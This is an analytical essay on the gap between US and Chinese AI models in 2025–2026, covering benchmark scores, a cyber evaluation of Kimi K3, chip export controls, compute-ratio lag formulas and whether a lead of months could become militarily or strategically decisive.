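Many news reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, whose data ran to March. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

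Such small percentages don't show that the two countries are nearly level, because many AI rating scales have an arbitrary zero point, so a percentage of the score has no clear meaning. Epoch AI, for instance, set its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On that scale, in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a gap of 5%. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the scores would have been 51.6 and 59.4, a gap of 13%.

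Even on the original scale, GPT-4 is only 21% behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three years later. A 3% gap would be almost five points, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

China Daily doesn't explain how Bloomberg Intelligence calculated its percentages, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. If the analysts used the same method throughout, the fall from 15% to 3% is evidence that Chinese models gained ground during 2026, whatever the 3% itself means.

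### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

The strongest evidence that China had nearly caught up was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Within hours it reached first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. NDTV reported that it was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, called K3 a genuinely capable model.

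A week later, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, only a month older, had reached step 11, so this was rapid progress for an open model. The best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

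The other test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

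Both results can be right. Arena's voters judge which answer looks better, usually on requests they can check quickly, and K3 was evidently excellent at that. The institutes tested whether a model can keep going through a long, hard task where most attempts fail. They called their findings preliminary and tested only cyber, so K3 may have been closer to the frontier in other areas. They did not convert the gap into months, but K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and was still well short of the best American models at a kind of work where those two had made some of the largest advances.

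Later scores give no sign that K3's successor closed the remaining gap. On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had changed its method, so these scores cannot be compared with its older ones. Still, 18 points was a large gap for that month, and it is hard to reconcile with the 3% that Bloomberg Intelligence had reported seven weeks earlier. Fable 5.2 may account for part of the difference, but the two figures probably measure different things.

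### The gap since January 2025

The gap has fluctuated since R1 came out. Epoch AI's scores show this best, because they put models from different dates on one scale. Most of the table comes from Epoch's comparison of the two countries. The o1 figures come from its study of the frontier, and the last row comes from its study of open models. The last column divides the gap by 14 points a year.

| Date | Leading Chinese model | Leading American model | Gap in points | Rough equivalent in months |
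|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 139.3 | OpenAI o1, 142.7 | 3 | 3 |
| July 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3, 145.3 | xAI Grok 4, 147.4 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2025 | Alibaba Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | Google Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 9 | 7 to 8 |
| April 2026 | Moonshot Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 8 | 6 to 7 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI revises them between editions, so the difference between the first two rows means nothing. The lags in months are even less precise, because the calculation assumes steady progress. Using its own method, Epoch AI never found a lag below four months. But the change in the second half of 2025 is too big to dismiss. The best Chinese score hardly moved between July and December, while the best American score rose by more than six points. By April 2026 Moonshot had made up most of the gain Chinese labs had missed, but American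 labs had gained about as much again.

The lag shortens when a new Chinese model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Someone who looked only at the first half of 2025 would have concluded that the Chinese argument was right and the gap was about to close, but would have agreed with Tang Jie after looking only at the second half. People wrote both kinds of commentary, often within a few days of a single release.

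Other measures show different trends. AISI's figures show the gap in cyber narrowing, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in the first half of 2026. CAISI's estimate of the overall gap fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but that compares two models released about two months apart. After the V4 Pro results, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's picture of a widening gap with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

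No measure from 2026 puts the best Chinese model ahead across a broad range of difficult tasks. K3 came closest, with first place in a single ranking on Arena. According to China Daily's account of the Stanford report, American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. This supports the Chinese argument, because it means the lead is small enough to disappear on some tests.

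In November, Ahmed warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as restrictions on chips and distillation took effect. He also cited Epoch AI's estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. That is almost exactly the average lag Epoch AI found for Chinese models between 2023 and 2025.

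## The Western reply that compute scale preserves the lead

Almost two years after R1, the best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by about half a year on most measures. Several Western writers expected something like this in early 2025. They agreed that training would keep getting cheaper, but thought that whoever had the most chips would use the same savings to build better models.

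### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei published the best-known version of this case about a week after R1 came out. He began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as labs spend more on training them. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A better method lowers the cost of reaching every score. If it halves the compute needed, a 40% model costs $5 million and a 60% model costs $50 million.

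A lab with a better method can train the same model for less, or a better model for the same money. Amodei argued that companies nearly always choose the better model because a smarter model is worth so much more, and that they end up spending more on training. His argument gives a commercial motive for the performance effect.

He then asked whether V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for what he called "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than Sonnet by a factor of two on the curve. On those guesses, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost. He judged DeepSeek "on-trend at best", but he did consider it new, and geopolitically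 important, that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

The calculation is only as reliable as his two guesses. If costs were falling by a factor of 2.5 a year, one of the rates measured for image classifiers, V3 should have cost a fifth as much as Sonnet, or about $9 million, and DeepSeek comfortably beat the trend. But under either assumption, DeepSeek did not do for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

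Amodei thought R1 was less impressive than V3. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. He was about half right, since Chinese labs kept releasing good reasoning models throughout 2025 and 2026, but their gap behind the leader on Epoch AI's index grew from about three points to eight or nine.

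His policy argument depends on scale. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. A Chinese company might smuggle in $1 billion worth of chips, but hiding $100 billion worth would be much harder. So controls that had failed to stop DeepSeek could still stop China from building such AI, at least for a time.

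### Experiments, customers and delay

Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, and Sihao Huang made a related case in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*. They thought it was too early to call the export controls a failure. Nvidia had designed the H800 to get around the first version of the controls, issued in October 2022, and Washington closed that loophole only a year later. Chinese companies were still using data centers full of chips they had bought before then. Heim and Huang expected the controls to start to hurt when those companies needed to replace or expand their data centers.

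They also pointed out that a lab needs chips for much more than the final training run. AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve customers, and the same chips can generate training data for the next model. A government will therefore find it harder to prevent any one training run than to hold back a whole industry. Even learning to use less compute takes chips, because engineers have to try many ideas to find the few that work. DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls.

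Gregory Allen of CSIS took a similar position in testimony to Congress in 2025. He saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the claim that huge numbers of advanced chips were no longer necessary. He noted that DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments before the training run it reported. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise argued that better access to chips lets American companies run far more experiments, which gives them a significant edge.

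Liang would only partly agree. He told his investors that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips, according to ifeng. But Huxiu summarized him as saying that China still has a talent gap because researchers short of compute run fewer experiments. Both may be true, since researchers can think of a new method with few chips but need many to find out whether it works in a large model.

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. They came close in July and then fell back. However, his main argument doesn't depend on American models being better. If both countries had equally good models, one with twenty times the compute could run twenty times as many copies. Tests that compare one model with another cannot measure this advantage.

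Amodei claims that more compute keeps American models ahead, which contradicts step 4 of the Chinese argument, that any lead is narrow and temporary. Heim claims instead that more compute lets the United States do more with models of any quality, which could be true even if step 4 is right about the models. Heim and Huang added that the advantage depends on the use. A government needs a lot of compute for mass surveillance, but a shortage hardly matters for an application with a single user.

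Heim's claim is especially awkward for China's strategy. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on deployment at scale. If deployment takes most of an AI company's compute, a shortage of chips does the most harm to the strategy China has chosen.

### Liang's figures

The most widely quoted Chinese figures on the compute gap come from the leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips from Nvidia's H series, which includes the H100, and that most of them had arrived in the previous month or two. He said the largest current models had about 800 billion active parameters, while Chinese models had tens of billions. By his estimate, training a model with 800 billion would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the chips needed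 for research.

Versions of the text differ on how these resources compare with America's. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes seen by a reporter at the Chinese outlet Yicai that put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, with about one-twentieth of the computing power. In ifeng's extracts, Liang gives the gap as 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months, before summing it up as two years and one-twentieth of the compute. Huxiu says only, in its summary, that DeepSeek is an order of magnitude short.

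"One-twentieth" could also mean two things. It may compare how many chips the two sides own, in which case a leading American lab would have about 400,000 H-equivalents. Or Liang may have meant that DeepSeek reproduces an American result two years later with a twentieth of the compute. That would be an efficiency gain of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 times a year, close to Amodei's guess of four. In that case the figure would reflect ordinary progress and would not measure the gap in chips. Liang's other figures do point to a large gap in resources, so the calculations below use a ratio of 20.

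Liang's count also casts doubt on an earlier estimate. Amodei relied on reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of this generation in January 2025, and guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many. If most of DeepSeek's 20,000 arrived in spring 2026, it had fewer than 10,000 before that. Part of the difference may be H20s, which are weaker for training, or chips that Liang counted as belonging to his hedge fund. But if Liang's count is roughly right, DeepSeek had far fewer chips in 2025 than Amodei thought. R1 would then be better evidence for step 1, that a lab with little compute can come near the frontier.

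A rough calculation shows what 20,000 chips can do. A model with 800 billion active parameters has about 22 times as many as V3, so training it on the same amount of text would take some 58 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's whole stock could supply that in four months, if the larger run were as efficient as V3's. If 70% of the chips were busy serving customers, in the middle of Heim and Huang's range, the run would take more than a year and leave nothing for experiments. (Liang's requirement of 50,000 GB300s is higher still, presumably because he assumed more text, more reinforcement learning or a shorter run.)

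In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang said the shortage of high-quality labeled data was mainly a matter of time, because Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only half a year. He said more money or chips would not speed this up, and he expected labs to mostly solve the problem within a year.

### Money and chips

Goldman Sachs projects that American cloud companies will spend roughly $1 trillion on capital investment in 2027, about eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. An investor at Liang's meeting suggested that the global leaders might each be investing on the scale of $100 billion, more than ten times what DeepSeek was raising.

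An eightfold difference in compute between the two countries can mean a larger one between their labs. Liang complained that China spreads its resources over too many companies, while the United States has about three that matter. If China had eight major labs and each country divided its compute equally among its major labs, an American lab would have about 21 times as much as a Chinese one. Liang expected only three or four Chinese competitors to survive, which would reduce the ratio to between eight and eleven even if China acquired no more chips.

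Washington loosened its chip controls at the start of 2026 and tightened them again in November. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case in January, instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips were subject to a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips.

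Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused delivery even before then.

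The chips in Hong Kong amount to thirty times DeepSeek's stock. By keeping them out, Beijing has caused part of China's current shortage. A government that expected AGI within a year or two, and thought the first country to have it would dominate the world, would probably have let the chips in. But Beijing may have had a reasonable fear that Washington would cut off the supply again.

The November rule also closes a route that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they could not import, in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing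 power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts serving such customers. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate DeepSeek trained V3, that many chips would take five months to train another V3. A company below the limit can therefore still repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024, but it cannot train anything near the current frontier.

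Renting computing power may have mattered more to Chinese companies than buying chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the following year, whereas licensed sales to China had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. The forecast may include lost sales to other customers in the five countries, so it is only a rough guide to how much computing power Chinese companies were renting.

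China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. Liang said that four of Huawei's new 950 chips do the work of one Nvidia chip and come out two years after it. OKDIARIO's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* (2026) objects that he did not say what kind of work or which number format he meant. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system will link 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72. By Liang's ratio, the Huawei system, which fills 160 cabinets, would match about 28 Nvidia racks.

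Liang also expected a Huawei chip to stay useful for three years at most and an Nvidia chip for five. A company would then need almost seven Huawei chips to replace one Nvidia chip for five years. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026) reports that Huawei assigned DeepSeek 16,000 chips, which Liang equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. Those 16,000 chips are 8% of the 200,000 he said he would need to train one model of the largest size.

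### The lag that a compute gap implies

The earlier lag formula held both sides' compute constant and let only their shared efficiency grow. If compute also grows, at the same rate on both sides, the lag in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

where $R$ is still the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and $G$ is the yearly growth in effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, $G$ is 15. With $R = 20$, the lag is $\ln 20 / \ln 15 = 1.1$ years, or about 13 months.

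| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Growth in compute per year | Growth in efficiency per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5 times | 3 times | 13 months |
| 20 times | 5 times | 60 times | 6 months |
| 20 times | 2 times | 3 times | 20 months |
| 8 times | 5 times | 3 times | 9 months |
| 4 times | 5 times | 3 times | 6 months |

The 13-month lag in the first row agrees well with what Liang told his investors, but the measured lags are mostly between four and eight months. With a ratio of 20, efficiency would have to grow about sixtyfold a year to explain such short lags, and the estimates discussed earlier were all fourfold or less. More likely, the ratio that matters for the best released models is closer to 4 than to 20, or Chinese labs are catching up partly by other means, such as distillation. The American labs' best unreleased models may also be further ahead than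 their released ones.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, not on talent or labeled data. It also assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into training and that the leader keeps no methods secret. Secrecy would lengthen the lag. The formula also omits distillation, which would shorten it.

Even with all these assumptions, the follower still reaches each level 13 months after the leader does, for as long as the growth continues. So Amodei's cost curve can explain why the United States stays ahead, but shutting China out completely would require something else, such as a level of capability that needs more chips than China can ever obtain.

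The lag changes if the two sides grow at different rates. If the leader's effective compute grows by $G_L$ a year and the follower's by $G_F$, the lag grows every year by

$$1 - \frac{\ln G_F}{\ln G_L}$$

years. Suppose export controls hold China's growth in compute to four times a year while America's stays at five. With efficiency growing threefold on both sides, $G_F$ is 12 and $G_L$ is 15, and the lag grows by one month a year. That is slow enough for ordinary ups and downs between releases to hide it for several years, which is consistent with Heim and Huang's warning that controls act with a delay.

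The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development, relied on the same reasoning. In its *Why America Wins*, China stays three to six months behind through 2028, even though it steals American methods and finished models. The group was impressed by DeepSeek and by China's infrastructure, but thought that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

### Whether the controls build a rival industry

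One Chinese response is that the compute gap is temporary, because American controls force China to build its own chips. Liang said that export controls and other changes in the industry had created an opportunity for Chinese chipmakers, according to 張's HK01 article *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解*. He thought the only remaining problem was production capacity. He expected the software problem to disappear within a year, since AI can now write much of the code that ties developers to Nvidia. According to Yicai's minutes, DeepSeek's own programming language for chips reduces performance by only 1–2%.

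Liang knows DeepSeek's software well, so his view of it deserves some weight, but production capacity remains a large problem. A CSIS analysis from early 2025, copied on the forum SemiWiki, predicted that Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC would remain several generations behind for many years, because China cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. Government officials also told CSIS that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei's Ascend 910B. Huawei's earlier output was therefore far higher than China could have achieved alone.

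China could also build a large chip industry without narrowing the gap. If Chinese and American compute both grew fivefold a year, the United States would still have 20 times as much. If Chinese compute grew tenfold a year while America's grew fivefold, China would catch up in a little over four years, too late to affect a contest that Amodei expected to reach its critical stage by 2027.

Some Americans agreed that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for years that keeping American companies out of China benefits their Chinese competitors, and the January licensing policy followed months of his lobbying. He also had a commercial interest in selling chips to China. His argument has since been weakened, because Beijing protected its chipmakers from the H200 even when Washington was willing to allow sales. The earlier controls may have convinced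 Beijing that it could not rely on American suppliers, but lifting them did not remove its incentive to build a Chinese industry.

### Whether electricity can make up for chips

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and builds power plants faster. Its supporters reason that data centers will eventually run short of power, not chips. A simple way to see when this matters is to write the available compute as

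$$C = \min(N s,\; P e)$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the speed of each, $P$ the power supply and $e$ the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. Only the smaller term counts.

OKDIARIO calculated that 50,000 GB300s in full racks would draw up to 99 megawatts before cooling and other overheads. A million of them would need about two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. China could easily supply that much electricity, but it doesn't have a million GB300s. For now, the number and speed of its chips limit its total compute, so building more power stations wouldn't increase it.

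Cheap electricity still helps a little. Liang expected to retire Huawei's chips early because after a couple of years they would use too much power for the work they do, and a company with cheap power can keep them longer. The argument would become much stronger if American companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they buy. Spending more would then no longer get them more compute, and $R$ would fall even if China's chips got no better.

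### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

Liang's third counter-reply is that a commercial company has no reason to make its models cheaper to run, because it earns more when they are expensive. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that American companies "don't have to do it", so they never develop the skill. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued in early 2025 that, if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the controls had in some respects backfired, because they pushed Chinese engineers into innovations that better-equipped Americans were not making.

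CAISI's price comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives Liang some support. But prices for American models of a given quality have also fallen quickly. Amodei noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price.

Liang also gave the best argument against his own claim. He told the investors that the lower his costs, the larger the model he can afford to train. American labs also want larger models and have a limited number of chips, so they have the same reason to use their chips well. They may care less about low prices, but that affects who wins the market for cheap AI rather than who has the best model.

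The Wire China published another reply to the view that scarcity breeds innovation. If having less compute led to better ideas, startups with very few chips would be leading the field, rather than companies that have spent over $500 million on them. This doesn't rule out that a moderate shortage could help where a severe one would not. But to make up for a twentyfold disadvantage in compute, scarcity would have to make Chinese labs twenty times as efficient as American ones, which can copy whatever DeepSeek publishes.

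Western critics of the controls also point to their results. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily tightened its restrictions. Almost all independent measurements show a longer current gap, and the article bases its estimate partly on a ranking of models by usage, which favors cheap ones. But the critics are right that years of controls have not produced the large and growing gap that some supporters of the controls hoped for.

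Anthropic looked at the same record and called the export controls "incredibly successful", attributing the narrow gap to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation. That explanation may well be correct, but it could account for a gap of almost any size.

The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much the controls add to the lag. If they have made the compute ratio four times what it would otherwise be, they add $\ln 4 / \ln 15$ years, or about six months, regardless of what the ratio would have been without them. If they have only doubled it, they add about three months.

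## Whether a lead of months can be decisive

If export controls add three to six months to China's lag, how much those months matter depends on how much AI can change in that time. Step 5 of the Chinese argument, that nobody can turn a narrow, temporary lead into lasting dominance, is most likely to hold if progress stays fairly slow. If progress speeds up a great deal, the claim depends on whether the leader can do anything with lasting effects before the follower catches up.

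### How much progress fits into a lead

According to Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, he found that leading technology projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. He compared that gap with the length of the takeoff, the time AI needs to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts ten years and the leader is seven months ahead, both projects go through nearly all of it together, and ideas pass between them. If it lasts three weeks, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If the takeoff is of intermediate length, the follower may start before the leader finishes and still be far behind, because most of an accelerating takeoff's progress comes near the end.

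We can illustrate this with the length of the tasks that AI can do. METR, an American organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. If it doubles every $d$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the leader's AI can do tasks that are longer by a factor of

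$$2^{L/d}$$

| Lag | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 |
| 18 months | 23 | about 260,000 |

If the leader's AI can do tasks 3.4 times as long as the follower's, it can do 27-hour tasks when the follower's can do eight-hour ones. That advantage is useful, but the follower can often split a long job into parts or give some of it to people. If the leader's AI can do tasks 128 times as long, it can do about six months of full-time work on its own when the follower's can do a day's.

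A country whose AI can do tasks 128 times as long does not have 128 times the military power. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements of task length above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

The doubling time could also shorten as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, and the follower goes through the same process seven months later.

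| Months since the leader began | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 7 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 42 |
| 19 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 640 |

The follower is seven months behind in every row, so the lead measured in months does not change. Goldstein and Salib say this kind of race has "momentum". In their example, an AI that is 5% better might make its owner 5% more likely to win a military conflict, while one that is 10% better might make its owner 20% more likely to win.

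Taken literally, the numbers in the table become infinite after 20 months. Actual progress would run into a limit first, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. The follower would reach the same limit seven months later, and the ratio would fall back to one. So even a very fast takeoff gives the leader only a temporary lead, unless it uses that time to stop the follower or to gain something the follower can't copy.

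Liang's view of AI progress fits badly with the simple version of the Chinese argument, in which a month's lead is always worth about the same. When an investor asked him whether AGI would arrive gradually, without a critical point, he answered that it "has no critical point, but it is non-linear", because AI can speed up AI research, according to The Low Down's translation of the leaked transcript. He saw no limit to scaling language models. He also said that DeepSeek now builds each model primarily to help its staff develop the next one, though AI can so far do that work only alongside people.

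If DeepSeek's next model speeds up development of the one after it, OpenAI's next model presumably does the same for OpenAI, and OpenAI has it sooner. The delay of up to a year that Liang allowed for would matter far more near the end of a non-linear path than it would now. He did not say that the first company to reach the end of that path would dominate the others, and he was explaining his research priorities at the time. But people who cite him for the view that leads are temporary should also mention that he expected progress to speed up.

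### Amodei's two worlds

In his January 2025 forecast for 2026 and 2027, Amodei claimed that a temporary lead might become a durable one. He was certain that American companies would have enough chips for the very powerful AI he expected by then. If China also had enough, he expected a bipolar world. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would own such AI, and the world would be unipolar "at least temporarily".

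He said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but that the kind of feedback shown in the second table above might sustain it. In a footnote he said the aim was to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's medical and economic benefits.

Amodei's description of the bipolar world gets less attention, but it bears on step 5 because he did not expect equally good AI to produce a balance of power. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and that this, together with its large industrial base, might give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If he is right, China's industrial base would also make up for some of a deficit in AI, so a small American lead in models might only make the two countries equal in power.

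In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI. But he thought Chinese policymakers were aiming instead for cheap models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. He gave the example of Unitree, a Chinese company that said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American firms have some of the best software for robots but may struggle to build as many.

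### What "decisive" can mean

Writers on both sides use "decisive" to mean at least three different outcomes, and a lead of months is much more likely to produce some of them than others.

A *temporary military benefit* lasts about as long as the lead. For example, a country might be able to find flaws in its rival's networks for half a year before the rival can find and repair them. *Lasting dominance* means that the rival cannot catch up for many years, although it can still govern and defend itself. *World domination*, Bostrom's standard, means that the leader could overcome every possible opponent.

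Amodei's phrase "commanding and long-lasting lead" describes lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner went further, writing in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", which comes close to world domination. He, too, made the importance of short leads conditional, in his case on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves itself. A few months could then, he argued, separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

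A decisive lead probably has to be large, according to *Against racing to AGI*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, the leader can defeat anyone one level below. But perhaps no one-level lead is decisive, and the leader needs to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. If we count each doubling of task length as a level, 15 levels take five years at the current rate and 15 months if the doubling time falls to one month. A lead of seven months would be too short in both cases, but long enough if doublings took two weeks.

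In Grace's discussion, Christiano gave another reason for doubt. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought this unlikely. He also argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. But his calculation is about small groups, and it is much less reassuring about countries. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need to become only three times as productive to match everyone else combined. The incentive to sell still applies to countries, but governments can stop their companies from selling abroad.

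Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to found the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a leader in AI could come to dominate even if progress is gradual. He reasoned that a leader could widen its lead by keeping its own innovations secret while using everyone else's. He was responding to a view close to the Chinese one, that many projects advance together, trade and theft spread each innovation, and coalitions form against the leader. He later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake, so it is better as a warning about secrecy than as an estimate of how far ahead a leader could get.

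*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) challenges what it calls the durable lead assumption. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. So far, according to the paper, these advantages "have not translated into durable capability gaps".

Each generation of American models gives its owners a lead of only a few months, but the United States as a country has stayed ahead for years, usually by about half a year. These successive leads could provide one temporary military benefit after another without ever bringing lasting dominance. Whether they bring dominance depends largely on what armed forces can do with each generation before it loses its value.

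### From better models to weapons

An army can't use a model as soon as a company finishes it. Alvin Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, noted that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive networks. He cited reports that planners of the recent operations against Iran had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, because certification was too slow. He thinks Chinese agencies face much shorter delays.

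Suppose the leader reaches some capability $L$ months before the follower, and the two need $d_L$ and $d_F$ months to put it into service. The leader's advantage in the field is

$$L + d_F - d_L$$

months. With a seven-month lead, a 12-month delay in the United States and (to invent a figure) a three-month delay in China, the result is −2. China would have the capability in service two months earlier, although its labs were seven months behind.

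A government that believed it had a decisive weapon would presumably hurry, so peacetime delays may be a poor guide to how fast it would move in an emergency. Some uses also need almost no procurement. For example, an intelligence agency can start searching foreign software for flaws as soon as it has access to the model.

Physical weapons are different because somebody has to build them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a historical argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength mainly depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, even a very good design is of little use until factories can produce it. Robotics has also advanced more slowly than software. Rendall and colleagues report the skeptics' view that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production.

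Aschenbrenner's main example in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, had dug in, and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, and expected superintelligence to produce decades of such progress quickly.

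We can ask how quickly. For a seven-month lead to contain 20 years of ordinary military progress, progress has to be 34 times as fast as usual, and for 30 years it has to be 51 times as fast. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers who consider a century of technological progress in a decade likely if nobody slows AI down. That is a tenfold acceleration, at which seven months contain about six years of progress. Six years matter in a war, but they are well short of the gap between the coalition and Iraq. (Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.)

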